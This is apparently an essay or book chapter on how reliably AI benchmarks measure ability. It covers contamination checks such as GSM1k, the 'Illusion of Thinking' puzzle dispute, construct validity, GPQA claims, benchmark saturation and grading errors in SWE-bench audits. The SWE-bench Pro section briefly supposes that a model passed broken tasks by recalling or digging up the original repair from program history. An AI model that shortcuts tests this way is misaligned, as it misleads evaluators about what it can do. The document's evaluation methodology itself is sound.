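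Much of the work went into making sure that the new problems were no harder. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, a difference that could easily be luck. Two language models that predated GSM8K, and so couldn't have trained on it, each scored about the same on both sets.

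Those checks make it hard to attribute a drop in score to the new problems being more difficult. The worst affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, well beyond the roughly 3.4 points that could be due to chance for a model scoring around 75%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

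A drop also doesn't mean that a model only memorises. Phi-2 lost 6 points, so its old score was too high. But it still solved more than half of the new problems, which shows that it could do some school arithmetic.

### Altered premises and more recent models

Evaluators can also make memorised answers less useful by changing a familiar rule, such as the order of the alphabet. In the ordinary alphabet, if *abc* changes to *abd*, then *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles of this kind using alphabets with some letters swapped or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, while the models did substantially worse. The invented alphabets therefore added little difficulty for people, but they could still add some for a model that has to keep track of unfamiliar symbols.

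Such findings go out of date quickly. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) collects many of them to argue that benchmark scores aren't a reliable sign of general ability. In one, GPT-4 scored almost 100% on some versions of a test about other people's false beliefs and 0% on two slightly different versions. This counts heavily against GPT-4 on that test but is weak evidence about models released three years later.

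Mitchell and her colleagues tested 2025 models on ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. They also asked for the rule. When OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models received the grids as numbers that stood for colours, and Gemini sometimes based its rule on the size of those numbers, which had no meaning in the puzzle. An evaluator could check for this by changing which number stands for which colour, which shouldn't affect a model that has found the intended rule.

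*PotARCin* (2026) makes a similar point with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It builds several exercises on the same rule from the public ARC puzzles, ranging from defining the rule to inverting it. The model scored between 66.8% and 91.0% on the five kinds of exercise, but only 37.6% on full tasks. If a full task requires all five exercises, and the model either grasped a rule or didn't, the full-task score should be close to 66.8%, the lowest of the five. If its successes on the exercises were unrelated, the full-task score should be about 30%, the product of the five scores. The actual score is much closer to 30%, so a correct answer to one exercise is weaker evidence than one might hope that the model can do the others. Some of the gap between the exercise and full-task scores may come from separate slips in each exercise. Without thinking time, the full-task score fell to 21.8%.

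### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models did worse on an American mathematics contest in 2025 than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 edition. That suggested contamination, but other differences between the two contests could also explain the gap. The study therefore used puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules.

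In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of actors and agents over a river. An actor can be with someone else's agent only if the actor's own agent is also there. One of the other two puzzles involves swapping rows of checkers, and the other involves rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, using up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a program checked every move.

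The models solved small puzzles but failed on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy was almost perfect with five disks and close to zero with eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

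In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the study had mistakenly scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, namely those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Lawsen also argued that large Hanoi puzzles ran into the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks is the largest puzzle whose solution fits into 64,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

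The output limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this in a corrected version and suggests that the models chose to stop early, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But a model that stops early leaves a list of moves that is correct up to where it ends, and Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version of their paper that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. They also removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.

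A better objection is that even a small error rate per move makes a model likely to fail a long enough puzzle. If the model gets each move right with probability $q$, and one wrong move spoils the attempt, it solves a puzzle of $2^n-1$ moves with probability $q^{2^n-1}$.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move | Chance of success if 99% of moves are right | Chance if 99.8% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
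| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0% | 0.03% |

So a sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. A person copying out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results. A model that solves five disks almost every time must get at least about 99.8% of its moves right, and at that rate it should solve eight disks more often than not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever did, so its errors must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. Random word choice wasn't the cause, at least for DeepSeek-R1, which did slightly worse with eight disks when the researchers removed that randomness.

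Later tests support part of each side's case. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, to keep each answer short. It still began to fail at about eight disks. The study also repeated River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. A puzzle is solvable if the boat holds at least four people or if the number of pairs $N$ and the boat's capacity $k$ satisfy $N \le 2k - 1$. Gemini had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, although the models in Apple's study had mostly failed at three pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

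Gemini also solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. This takes 197 crossings but almost no search, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had argued.

Newer models haven't settled the matter. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer systems such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again reports a sharp collapse on long puzzles. By contrast, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system built on language models that completed a Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. This shows that a model can complete such a task with the right software around it, but not that it can do so alone in one long answer. *LEAD* (2026) investigates where the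 mistakes come from by giving models the best strategy and recording whether they chose a wrong move or lost track of where the pieces were.

Whether writing a program should count as solving Tower of Hanoi depends on what the test is meant to show. If the goal is to get the right moves, a program should count. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether models can carry out a long procedure themselves, which writing a program doesn't test. Writing one is also weak evidence of reasoning, because programs for this puzzle are common online and a model may have memorised one. A fairer test would ask for a program that solves an altered version of the puzzle.

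As the dispute shows, a drop in score on any of these tests counts against an ability only if the new version is no harder and the model can give the answer within the test's limits. Failures on the impossible River Crossing puzzles therefore don't count, and neither do failures on Hanoi with 13 or more disks, where the answer didn't fit. Hanoi with eight disks fits the limits but takes many more moves than Hanoi with five, so failing it shows that a model can't reliably carry out 255 moves, but doesn't show that it fails to understand the puzzle.

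### Finding test items in the training data

All these comparisons detect contamination indirectly, through its effect on scores. Searching the training data for the test items is more direct. Developers commonly remove any document that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. This method misses reworded items, although software that compares meanings can catch some of them. Outsiders usually can't do the search because few developers publish their training data.

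Finding a test item in the training data doesn't prove that it raised the model's score, either. The developers of Llemma, a mathematics model, found a few GSM8K problems in its public training data. But when Zhang and colleagues gave Llemma new problems, its score hardly dropped.

Evaluators can also measure how predictable the test items are to the model. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it saw in training. For an item of $c$ characters, made of text fragments $x_1, x_2, \dots$, Zhang and colleagues calculated

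$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the next fragment after seeing the previous ones. Models that found GSM8K more predictable also tended to lose more on the new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The models with the lowest and highest values were two versions of the same model, Mixtral-8x22b, and had similar drops. Ordinary or formulaic text is predictable even to a model that has never seen it, so a high value isn't proof of contamination.

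Another approach is to ask the model to reproduce the data. Fodor describes a study in which GPT-4 had learned five out of seven public datasets well enough to generate accurate samples from them. Accurate reproduction is strong evidence that a model was exposed to the data, but a model that fails the test may still have learned from items it can't recite.

None of these methods detects when a model has been trained on similar questions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B's score fell more than most models' scores on the new arithmetic problems, yet it wasn't especially good at predicting the text of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K leaked in through the training that rewarded the model's reasoning steps. Developers may also collect training material that resembles a benchmark, or choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Fodor calls learning a type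 of question "task contamination", and reports an estimate that it added about 20 points to the scores of GPT-3 models on older benchmarks.

New numbers don't remove this advantage. They can also make the questions harder, so even a large drop in scores needs careful interpretation. Fodor cites GPT-4's fall from 65% on published physics questions to 26% on freshly generated ones as a sign of extensive contamination. That may be right, but without a check like the one for GSM1k, nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to harder questions.

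### Keeping the questions secret

Held-out items prevent most of these problems. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme that uses them, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, organisations submit datasets that the public can't access, each with a meaningful task, and developers submit models to be tested on them. The first round, planned for August 2026, was to cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST tests every model on the same data with the same scoring, and doesn't intend the data for training.

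Asking developers to submit their models also keeps the test questions from reaching them, if the tests run on NIST's own isolated system. To test closed models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies that ran the models. They thought these companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but kept a few in reserve in case they did.

When test questions are kept secret, outsiders can't check them for ambiguity or look for errors in the answer key. They also can't repeat the test without the owner's help, and they have to trust that the owner hasn't shown the questions to any developer in advance. Even a secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps the best one is gradually fitting it to the hidden questions.

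Zhang and colleagues reduced some of these drawbacks by publishing 50 example problems and promising to release the rest by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Readers could eventually check all the questions, and by then the test would be too easy to need protecting.

Held-out items also don't prevent shortcuts. If the email test's makers wrote 50 secret threads in the same style as the old ones, the agreed date would usually still come last, and a program that copied the last date would score about 84% again. They would need to vary the secret threads as well.

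## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

Suppose the makers of the email test write new threads, keep them secret and vary where the agreed date appears. A model that still passes can find the agreed meeting in threads of that kind. But if the makers call their test "Office Communication", readers will take the score as a measure of a much broader ability, and keeping the threads secret and varied doesn't justify that reading.

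Psychologists have long had this problem because they can't check an anxiety test by observing anxiety directly, the way an employer can check a typing test by watching people type. They call an abstract quality like anxiety a construct. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers should validate a test of a construct by checking its scores against what theory predicts. If anxious people sleep badly and avoid crowds, people with high scores should do both, and the scores should have little to do with vocabulary. The more of these predictions hold, the stronger the case that the test measures anxiety.

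On this view, validity is a property of a particular inference drawn from a test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

### Evidence that a test measures an ability

A test's makers first need to define the ability they want to measure. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) criticises AI researchers for tending to go from a loose idea, such as "reasoning", straight to a set of questions without defining the idea precisely. The makers of GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, were more precise. They described school problems that need only basic arithmetic, and said that the difficulty comes from combining reading comprehension with logical reasoning. Readers therefore know that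 a model may fail a problem because it misunderstood the text.

A benchmark's items should also cover the full ability it names. AIME, an American mathematics contest whose questions often serve as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

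Two benchmarks that both measure mathematical ability should mostly agree about which models are good at it. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, hopes that many flawed mathematics benchmarks can together give a reliable estimate, because their errors average out. That should work for unrelated errors, such as occasional mistakes in the answer keys, but not for a weakness that all the benchmarks share. If they all accept only a short numerical answer, for example, averaging ten of them still won't show whether a model can write a proof.

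Agreement also means little unless the scores diverge from measures of *other* abilities, a property psychologists call discriminant validity. This is hard to show for language models, because larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Kearns found that when researchers use standard statistical methods to look for a few abilities underlying many benchmark scores, the main "ability" is often little more than the model's size.

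A partial correlation shows how much agreement remains between benchmarks $A$ and $B$ among models of the same size $S$:

$$r_{AB\cdot S} = \frac{r_{AB}-r_{AS}\,r_{BS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AS}^2)(1-r_{BS}^2)}}$$

Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with each other, and each correlates at 0.9 with model size. After controlling for size, the correlation between them is only 0.21, so most of their apparent agreement comes from size. If they correlated at 0.95 with each other, the correlation after controlling for size would be 0.74, which is much better evidence that they measure something in common besides size.

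Removing the effect of size altogether goes too far, though, because size is one reason a model is good at mathematics. In Kearns's statistical model, size influences a few abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. This statistical model fitted results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard better than the psychologists' usual method, and it predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than a method that computer scientists had developed.

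A benchmark score should predict performance outside the test. MedQA, for example, consists of medical exam questions, and an obvious check on its scores is how well doctors do with a model's help. If models with higher MedQA scores don't help doctors more, a hospital shouldn't use those scores to choose a model for its doctors.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers provide such evidence. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445.

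For each paper, a reviewer answered a long list of questions about how the authors defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. The table lists the review's eight recommendations alongside its main findings.

| Recommendation | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78.2% of papers gave a definition, but about half of the definitions were contested |
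| Measure that ability and nothing else | 21.1% required a structured answer format, which can be difficult in itself |
| Choose representative items | 12.3% used only whatever data was readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% took items from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% from human exams and other existing sources |
| Prepare for contamination | No percentage reported |
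| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | No percentage reported |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% offered some evidence |

The review's detailed tallies show that only 23 papers, or about 5%, compared their benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting. The review reports this figure as 31.2%, but that includes 119 papers that counted because the reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic. The scarcity of such comparisons is probably the most serious gap, since they are the most direct way to find out whether a score predicts anything useful.

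These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and gave the same answer 68% of the time on average. They agreed less often on matters of judgement, such as how realistic a task is and how the authors had sampled their items. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good benchmark.

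Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K. They suggest that its makers rate how much reading and how much reasoning each problem requires, keep some problems secret, and sort the models' mistakes into types. They would also let models answer with an arithmetic expression and have the grader calculate the result, so that a multiplication error doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but that using it as evidence of logical reasoning in general is problematic.

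### Three claims from one GPQA score

GPQA contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a score of 87% on GPQA under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, used this example in her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* and noted that other developers make the same claim.

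*Measurement to Meaning* sets out a framework for cases like this, which is also the basis of Stanford HAI's policy brief. The reader identifies what the claim is about, states the claim, and then asks whether the evidence supports it. The claim may be about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which can't. The further the criterion or construct is from what the test measured, the more evidence the claim needs.

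The most modest claim is that the model can answer questions like those in GPQA. This ability is a criterion that GPQA measures directly, so the remaining doubts are about coverage and test conditions. The experts who wrote the questions may have neglected some subfields, and the mix of subjects affects the score. A model that gets 95% of physics questions and 75% of chemistry questions right will score 85% on an even mix of the two, but 80% if three-quarters of the questions are about chemistry. To check the claim, an evaluator could list the main subfields, have different experts write new questions for each one, and run the model again. If people will ask questions in other formats, the evaluator should test those too.

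The claim that the model reasons at graduate level is about a construct, an ability that can't be observed directly, so it needs much more evidence. The evaluator has to define such reasoning and separate it from knowledge. One way is to write pairs of questions that depend on the same scientific facts, where one question asks for the facts and the other requires several steps of reasoning from them. If GPQA measures reasoning, its scores across many models should correlate more strongly with scores on the multi-step questions than with scores on the recall questions. GPQA scores should also agree with other assessments of reasoning, such as interviews in which scientists ask the model to defend and revise its answers.

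GPQA tried to rule out simple lookup by comparing experts with non-experts who could search the web. The experts did better, which suggests that the questions require specialised understanding, at least from people. However, Salaudeen and colleagues note that a time limit may have made the questions harder for the human participants in a way that has nothing to do with reasoning. A model may also have learned in training the facts that the searchers couldn't find in time.

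Reuel isn't convinced that GPQA is a good indicator of graduate-level reasoning, and says that it doesn't necessarily test reasoning at all. This may be a little harsh, because it's probably hard to answer many of the physics questions without deriving something. But GPQA covers only three sciences, and even strong evidence of reasoning in those subjects wouldn't support a claim about others, since a model could reason well about physics and badly about psychology.

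The claim that the model can help with research is also about a criterion, but GPQA doesn't measure it. Research includes choosing a question, designing a study and noticing that a result looks wrong, whereas GPQA supplies both the question and four possible answers. Batalis gives a similar example from biology, where a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

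An evaluator could test this claim without settling what reasoning is. Researchers could use a dozen models with a wide range of GPQA scores for the same kinds of work, and independent experts could judge the results without knowing which model had helped. If the models with higher scores were consistently more helpful, GPQA would be a useful predictor, whatever it measures. The wide range is necessary because among models that all score around 90%, other differences would easily hide the relationship. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that any of the models helped enough, so the experts would also need to judge some work that researchers did without a model.

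An evaluator could instead argue in two steps, from GPQA to scientific reasoning and from scientific reasoning to research. They would first have to establish that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, and also show how that reasoning contributes to research. This extra work makes the direct comparison look attractive, despite its drawbacks.

How much evidence a claim needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues would accept less evidence for a model that plays puzzle games than for one that helps decide which patients need urgent care. Similarly, a laboratory that dismisses its research assistants because of a model's GPQA score could harm itself, while a student who tries the same model on homework risks little.

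### Choosing an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice questions are popular because they are easy to score. In the review, 40.0% of benchmarks used them for at least some items, including 18.5% that used nothing else. But the options give a model ways to find the right answer that it wouldn't have without them. It can guess among them, rule out the implausible ones, or work backwards by trying each one in an equation.

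Suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions, and on the rest can narrow the choice to $m$ options before guessing. Its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

GPQA offers four options per question. If a model that scores 87% guesses at random among all four whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows about 83% of the answers. If it can always eliminate two wrong options and guesses between the other two, it knows only 74%. The score is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the evaluator would have to ask the questions again without the options. Some questions would need rewriting, because "which of the following" makes no sense without the list.

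Eliminating wrong answers is a real skill and sometimes useful. A doctor who asks a model which of four diagnoses best fits the symptoms is asking a multiple-choice question, but someone who asks what is wrong with a patient needs the model to produce the right diagnosis without a list of options.

People or models have to grade written answers, which costs more and introduces errors. Many benchmarks also require a particular format, such as JSON, and a model may be able to answer correctly but get the format wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing separately whether models can follow the format, and letting them try again after a formatting mistake.

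### Human exams

Developers like to report that a model has passed a medical or legal exam, since most people know what it means when a person passes one. But these exams rely on facts about people that may not hold for models.

A medical licensing exam doesn't test everything a doctor needs. Candidates have usually spent years in training, where teachers watched them talk to patients, and examiners can assume that anyone who knows the drug doses can also tell when a patient is in pain. In people, the abilities an exam tests tend to come with many that it doesn't. A model may have a different combination of abilities, so the same score justifies fewer assumptions about what the exam doesn't test.

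Examiners also write questions with human weaknesses in mind. They don't ask the same question in five wordings, because a student who understands it once will nearly always understand it again. Models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, so asking them all five would be informative. A model that has seen thousands of past papers may also solve a problem from memory when a student who has seen twenty would need to understand it.

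The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that misreads diagrams might fail an exam and still be useful in a job where all the material is text.

Exam scores may still be useful for models, but evaluators have to validate them again. An exam may predict how well people do in their first year of work, but that correlation comes from data on people. To use the exam for models, evaluators would need to show that models with higher scores also do better at that work.

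### Human baselines

Of the papers in the review, 32.4% compared models with people. Human baselines are useful but expensive to build well, because the evaluator has to recruit suitable people, give them the same items under comparable conditions, motivate them to try, and grade their answers in the same way as the model's. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes human baselines as often unavailable or inconsistently measured.

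Readers most often misread claims of "superhuman" performance by mistaking which humans the model was compared with. Kearns notes that researchers use the term when a model beats the *average* human accuracy on a benchmark. That average may come from specialists, students or people doing online tasks for small payments, and a model that beats it may still score below the best of them.

Comparing a model with human experts is more confusing when a test covers several subjects. On a science test with equal parts biology, physics and chemistry, specialists might score 80% in their own subject and 30% in the other two, for an average of about 47%. A model that scores 70% in every subject would beat all of them overall but score lower than the specialist in each subject. A newspaper could truthfully report that either did better, depending on whether it compared overall scores or scores in each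 specialist's own subject.

People can also be more accurate as a group than alone. If five experts each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right 94% of the time. A model that scores 88% is better than any one of them but worse than the group. Real experts often make the same mistakes, so the benefit of voting is usually smaller. A company should compare the model with the way it does the work now, whether that is a committee or a single employee who may be tired.

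Baselines drawn from only a few people are also unreliable. In the invented email test, two office assistants got 95 of 100 answers right. That's a reasonable estimate for those two people, but two people are too few to show much about how office assistants vary. If the evaluator had recruited two others, the baseline might have been 85%, and the model's 84% would have looked like human-level performance.

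### Scores at the ceiling

Once the best models solve nearly every item, a benchmark can no longer show which model is best, or how much harder the problems could get before the models failed. But if the benchmark is valid and covers the task well, a score close to 100% may still show that a model has mastered the task, which is good news for anyone who needs that task done.

Small differences between scores near 100% can matter a great deal in practice. A model that is right 99% of the time makes half as many mistakes as one that is right 98% of the time. But an evaluator who gave each model a separate set of questions would need about 2,300 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, the key's error rate will be as large as the difference between the models.

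Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems reachable. Passing the human baseline isn't enough, since models may still differ clearly above it. To measure saturation, they take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, and calculate

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

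where SE is the standard error of the difference. $S$ is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with the uncertainty. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had a value of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high.

That figure depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, with a best score of 94% and a fifth-best of 92%. Treating the 400 items as 20 gives $S = 0.94$, or very high saturation. Using all 400 gives 0.29, which counts as low. When the researchers used the full item counts across their whole collection, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% of them kept the same label. So the ranking of benchmarks by saturation is fairly trustworthy, but the claim that nearly half are saturated is not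 a firm result. The formula also gives a high value when the top models are stuck at similar low scores, even though they haven't mastered the benchmark.

The study tests some popular ideas about how to make benchmarks last. Open-ended questions didn't stay better at separating models than multiple-choice questions did. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, but the study included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. Benchmarks put together by experts seemed to last longer. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation depends on the standard error, which shrinks as a benchmark gets more items.

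Saturation also removes some of the evidence for construct validity. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that when all the models score nearly the same on a benchmark, there is no variation left for factor analysis, the standard method of finding common abilities behind many scores. Those models' scores then can't show whether the benchmark agrees with others.

Developers often stop reporting saturated benchmarks. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on the older tests MMLU and MATH-500, where Indian models show their strongest results. A missing score doesn't imply a low one, because the developer may have thought the test too easy to be interesting.

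*How* models solve easy problems may still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this by recreating benchmark saturation with past models. The researchers took items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and kept only the newer models' correct solutions. Another language model compared these solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how the newer models would do on harder items. Across 16 models, the average squared error of the predictions was about a fifth that of a baseline that ignored the solutions.

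The baseline was easy to beat, however. It assumed that each new model would match the average model of the previous half-year, although new models are usually better. A fairer comparison would have extended the recent trend. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, when a warning would have been most valuable. It worked much worse in coding, cybersecurity and science when the researchers hid the models' reasoning, which many companies don't release. For now, the method seems more useful as a supplement to harder tests than as a replacement for them.

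### Ranking models with imperfect benchmarks

Most people use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that purpose a benchmark doesn't have to measure exactly what its name suggests. If scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad reliably predict how well models answer textbook questions in linear algebra, a teacher can use them to choose a model for such questions, whether or not the Olympiad measures "mathematical reasoning".

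Kearns's finding about size supports this reply. When most benchmarks largely reflect the same general strength, almost any of them will separate a strong model from a weak one. This overlap also makes it hard to show that a benchmark measures reasoning in particular, so a benchmark can rank models quite well and still have a misleading name.

There is also some evidence that progress on benchmarks carries over to other tasks. Stanford HAI says that new training procedures and network designs that do better on benchmarks tend to produce better models for other tasks too. But that evidence is about methods of building models. People now use benchmarks to judge how useful finished models are, often without checking that the scores predict usefulness.

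Benchmark scores are most useful for choosing between two models when the gap between them is large and the intended work resembles the test. If the models are only a few points apart, their order may change with a different harness or a new sample of questions. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough for the work. A laboratory with forty models to choose from can sensibly use GPQA scores to cut the list to five, but it then has to try those five on its own work.

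## When passes and failures are scored wrongly

A laboratory that tries five models on its own work still has to decide which attempts succeeded, and it can get this wrong. A false failure is a correct attempt that the grader rejects, which lowers the score. A false pass is a wrong or unfinished attempt that the grader accepts, which raises it. If a model truly succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the grader rejects a fraction $f$ of the correct attempts and accepts a fraction $g$ of the others, the expected score is

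$$p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

If a grader fails 10% of correct attempts and passes 10% of incorrect ones, a model that truly succeeds 80% of the time will score 74%, and one that succeeds 5% of the time will score 14%. The grader somewhat understates the strong model's success rate and almost triples the weak one's. Extra runs don't correct either score, so someone has to check individual attempts.

### Correct work that fails

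The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real bug fixes in open-source programs. A model is given the program and a description of the bug, and its fix must pass a set of tests it isn't shown. Those tests came with the original fix, so they sometimes check how the original programmer fixed the bug as well as whether it is gone.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

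In 49 of the 82, the tests required some detail that the description didn't. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram-drawing program take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data to expect. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a model that repaired the program but gave its function another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked that three had been fixed. The other seven had assorted issues.

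It's easy to misquote this result as "59% of SWE-bench Verified is broken". OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, which is where false failures collect. As a share of the whole benchmark, the audit found

$$\frac{0.594 \times 138}{500} \approx \frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%$$

The true share is at least 16%, because this audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones, and an audit that starts from failures will mostly miss these false passes.

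Readers can't correct a published score just by removing the 82 faulty problems from the total, because the result depends on how many of them the model solved. A model that scored 80% solved 400 of the 500 problems. If it failed all 82 faulty ones, it solved 400 of the other 418, or 96%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the model also solved 31 of the faulty problems, it solved only 369 of the other 418, or 88%. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its findings without the verdict on each problem, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

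OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1% of all the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. These percentages could be too low, because the engineers didn't review the tasks that the filter didn't flag, or too high, because people who see only suspicious tasks may become quick to find fault.

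A model can pass a task that the engineers considered broken. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers' main complaint about roughly 69 tasks was that their tests were too lenient. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other main fault, such as a hidden requirement. The model may have guessed the requirement from the surrounding code, but it may also have remembered the original repair or found it in the program's history. A pass on a task that nobody could solve from its description is a reason to suspect contamination.

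A reader with access to the logs can look for false failures by first reading the grader's reasons on items that every strong model failed. If the grader rejected an answer over something the instructions never mentioned, the item is flawed. An item that weak models pass and strong ones fail is also suspicious.

The test software can fail as well. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, found and fixed several problems in the software it used to run SWE-bench Pro, and checked its set-up by reproducing the published results for GPT-5.4 (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a test of design work, has an archive of 32 older results selected from 66 attempts. Of those 66 attempts, 31 ended in errors and three ran out of time. Counting these 34 as failures might understate the model's ability, since a server crash may not be the model's fault, but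 dropping them would overstate it if the model's own actions caused some of the crashes. *DRAFT-Bench* rightly doesn't use the archived results to estimate how reliably a model succeeds at the first attempt. A report should state how many runs ended in errors and how they were counted.

### Partial credit and full completion

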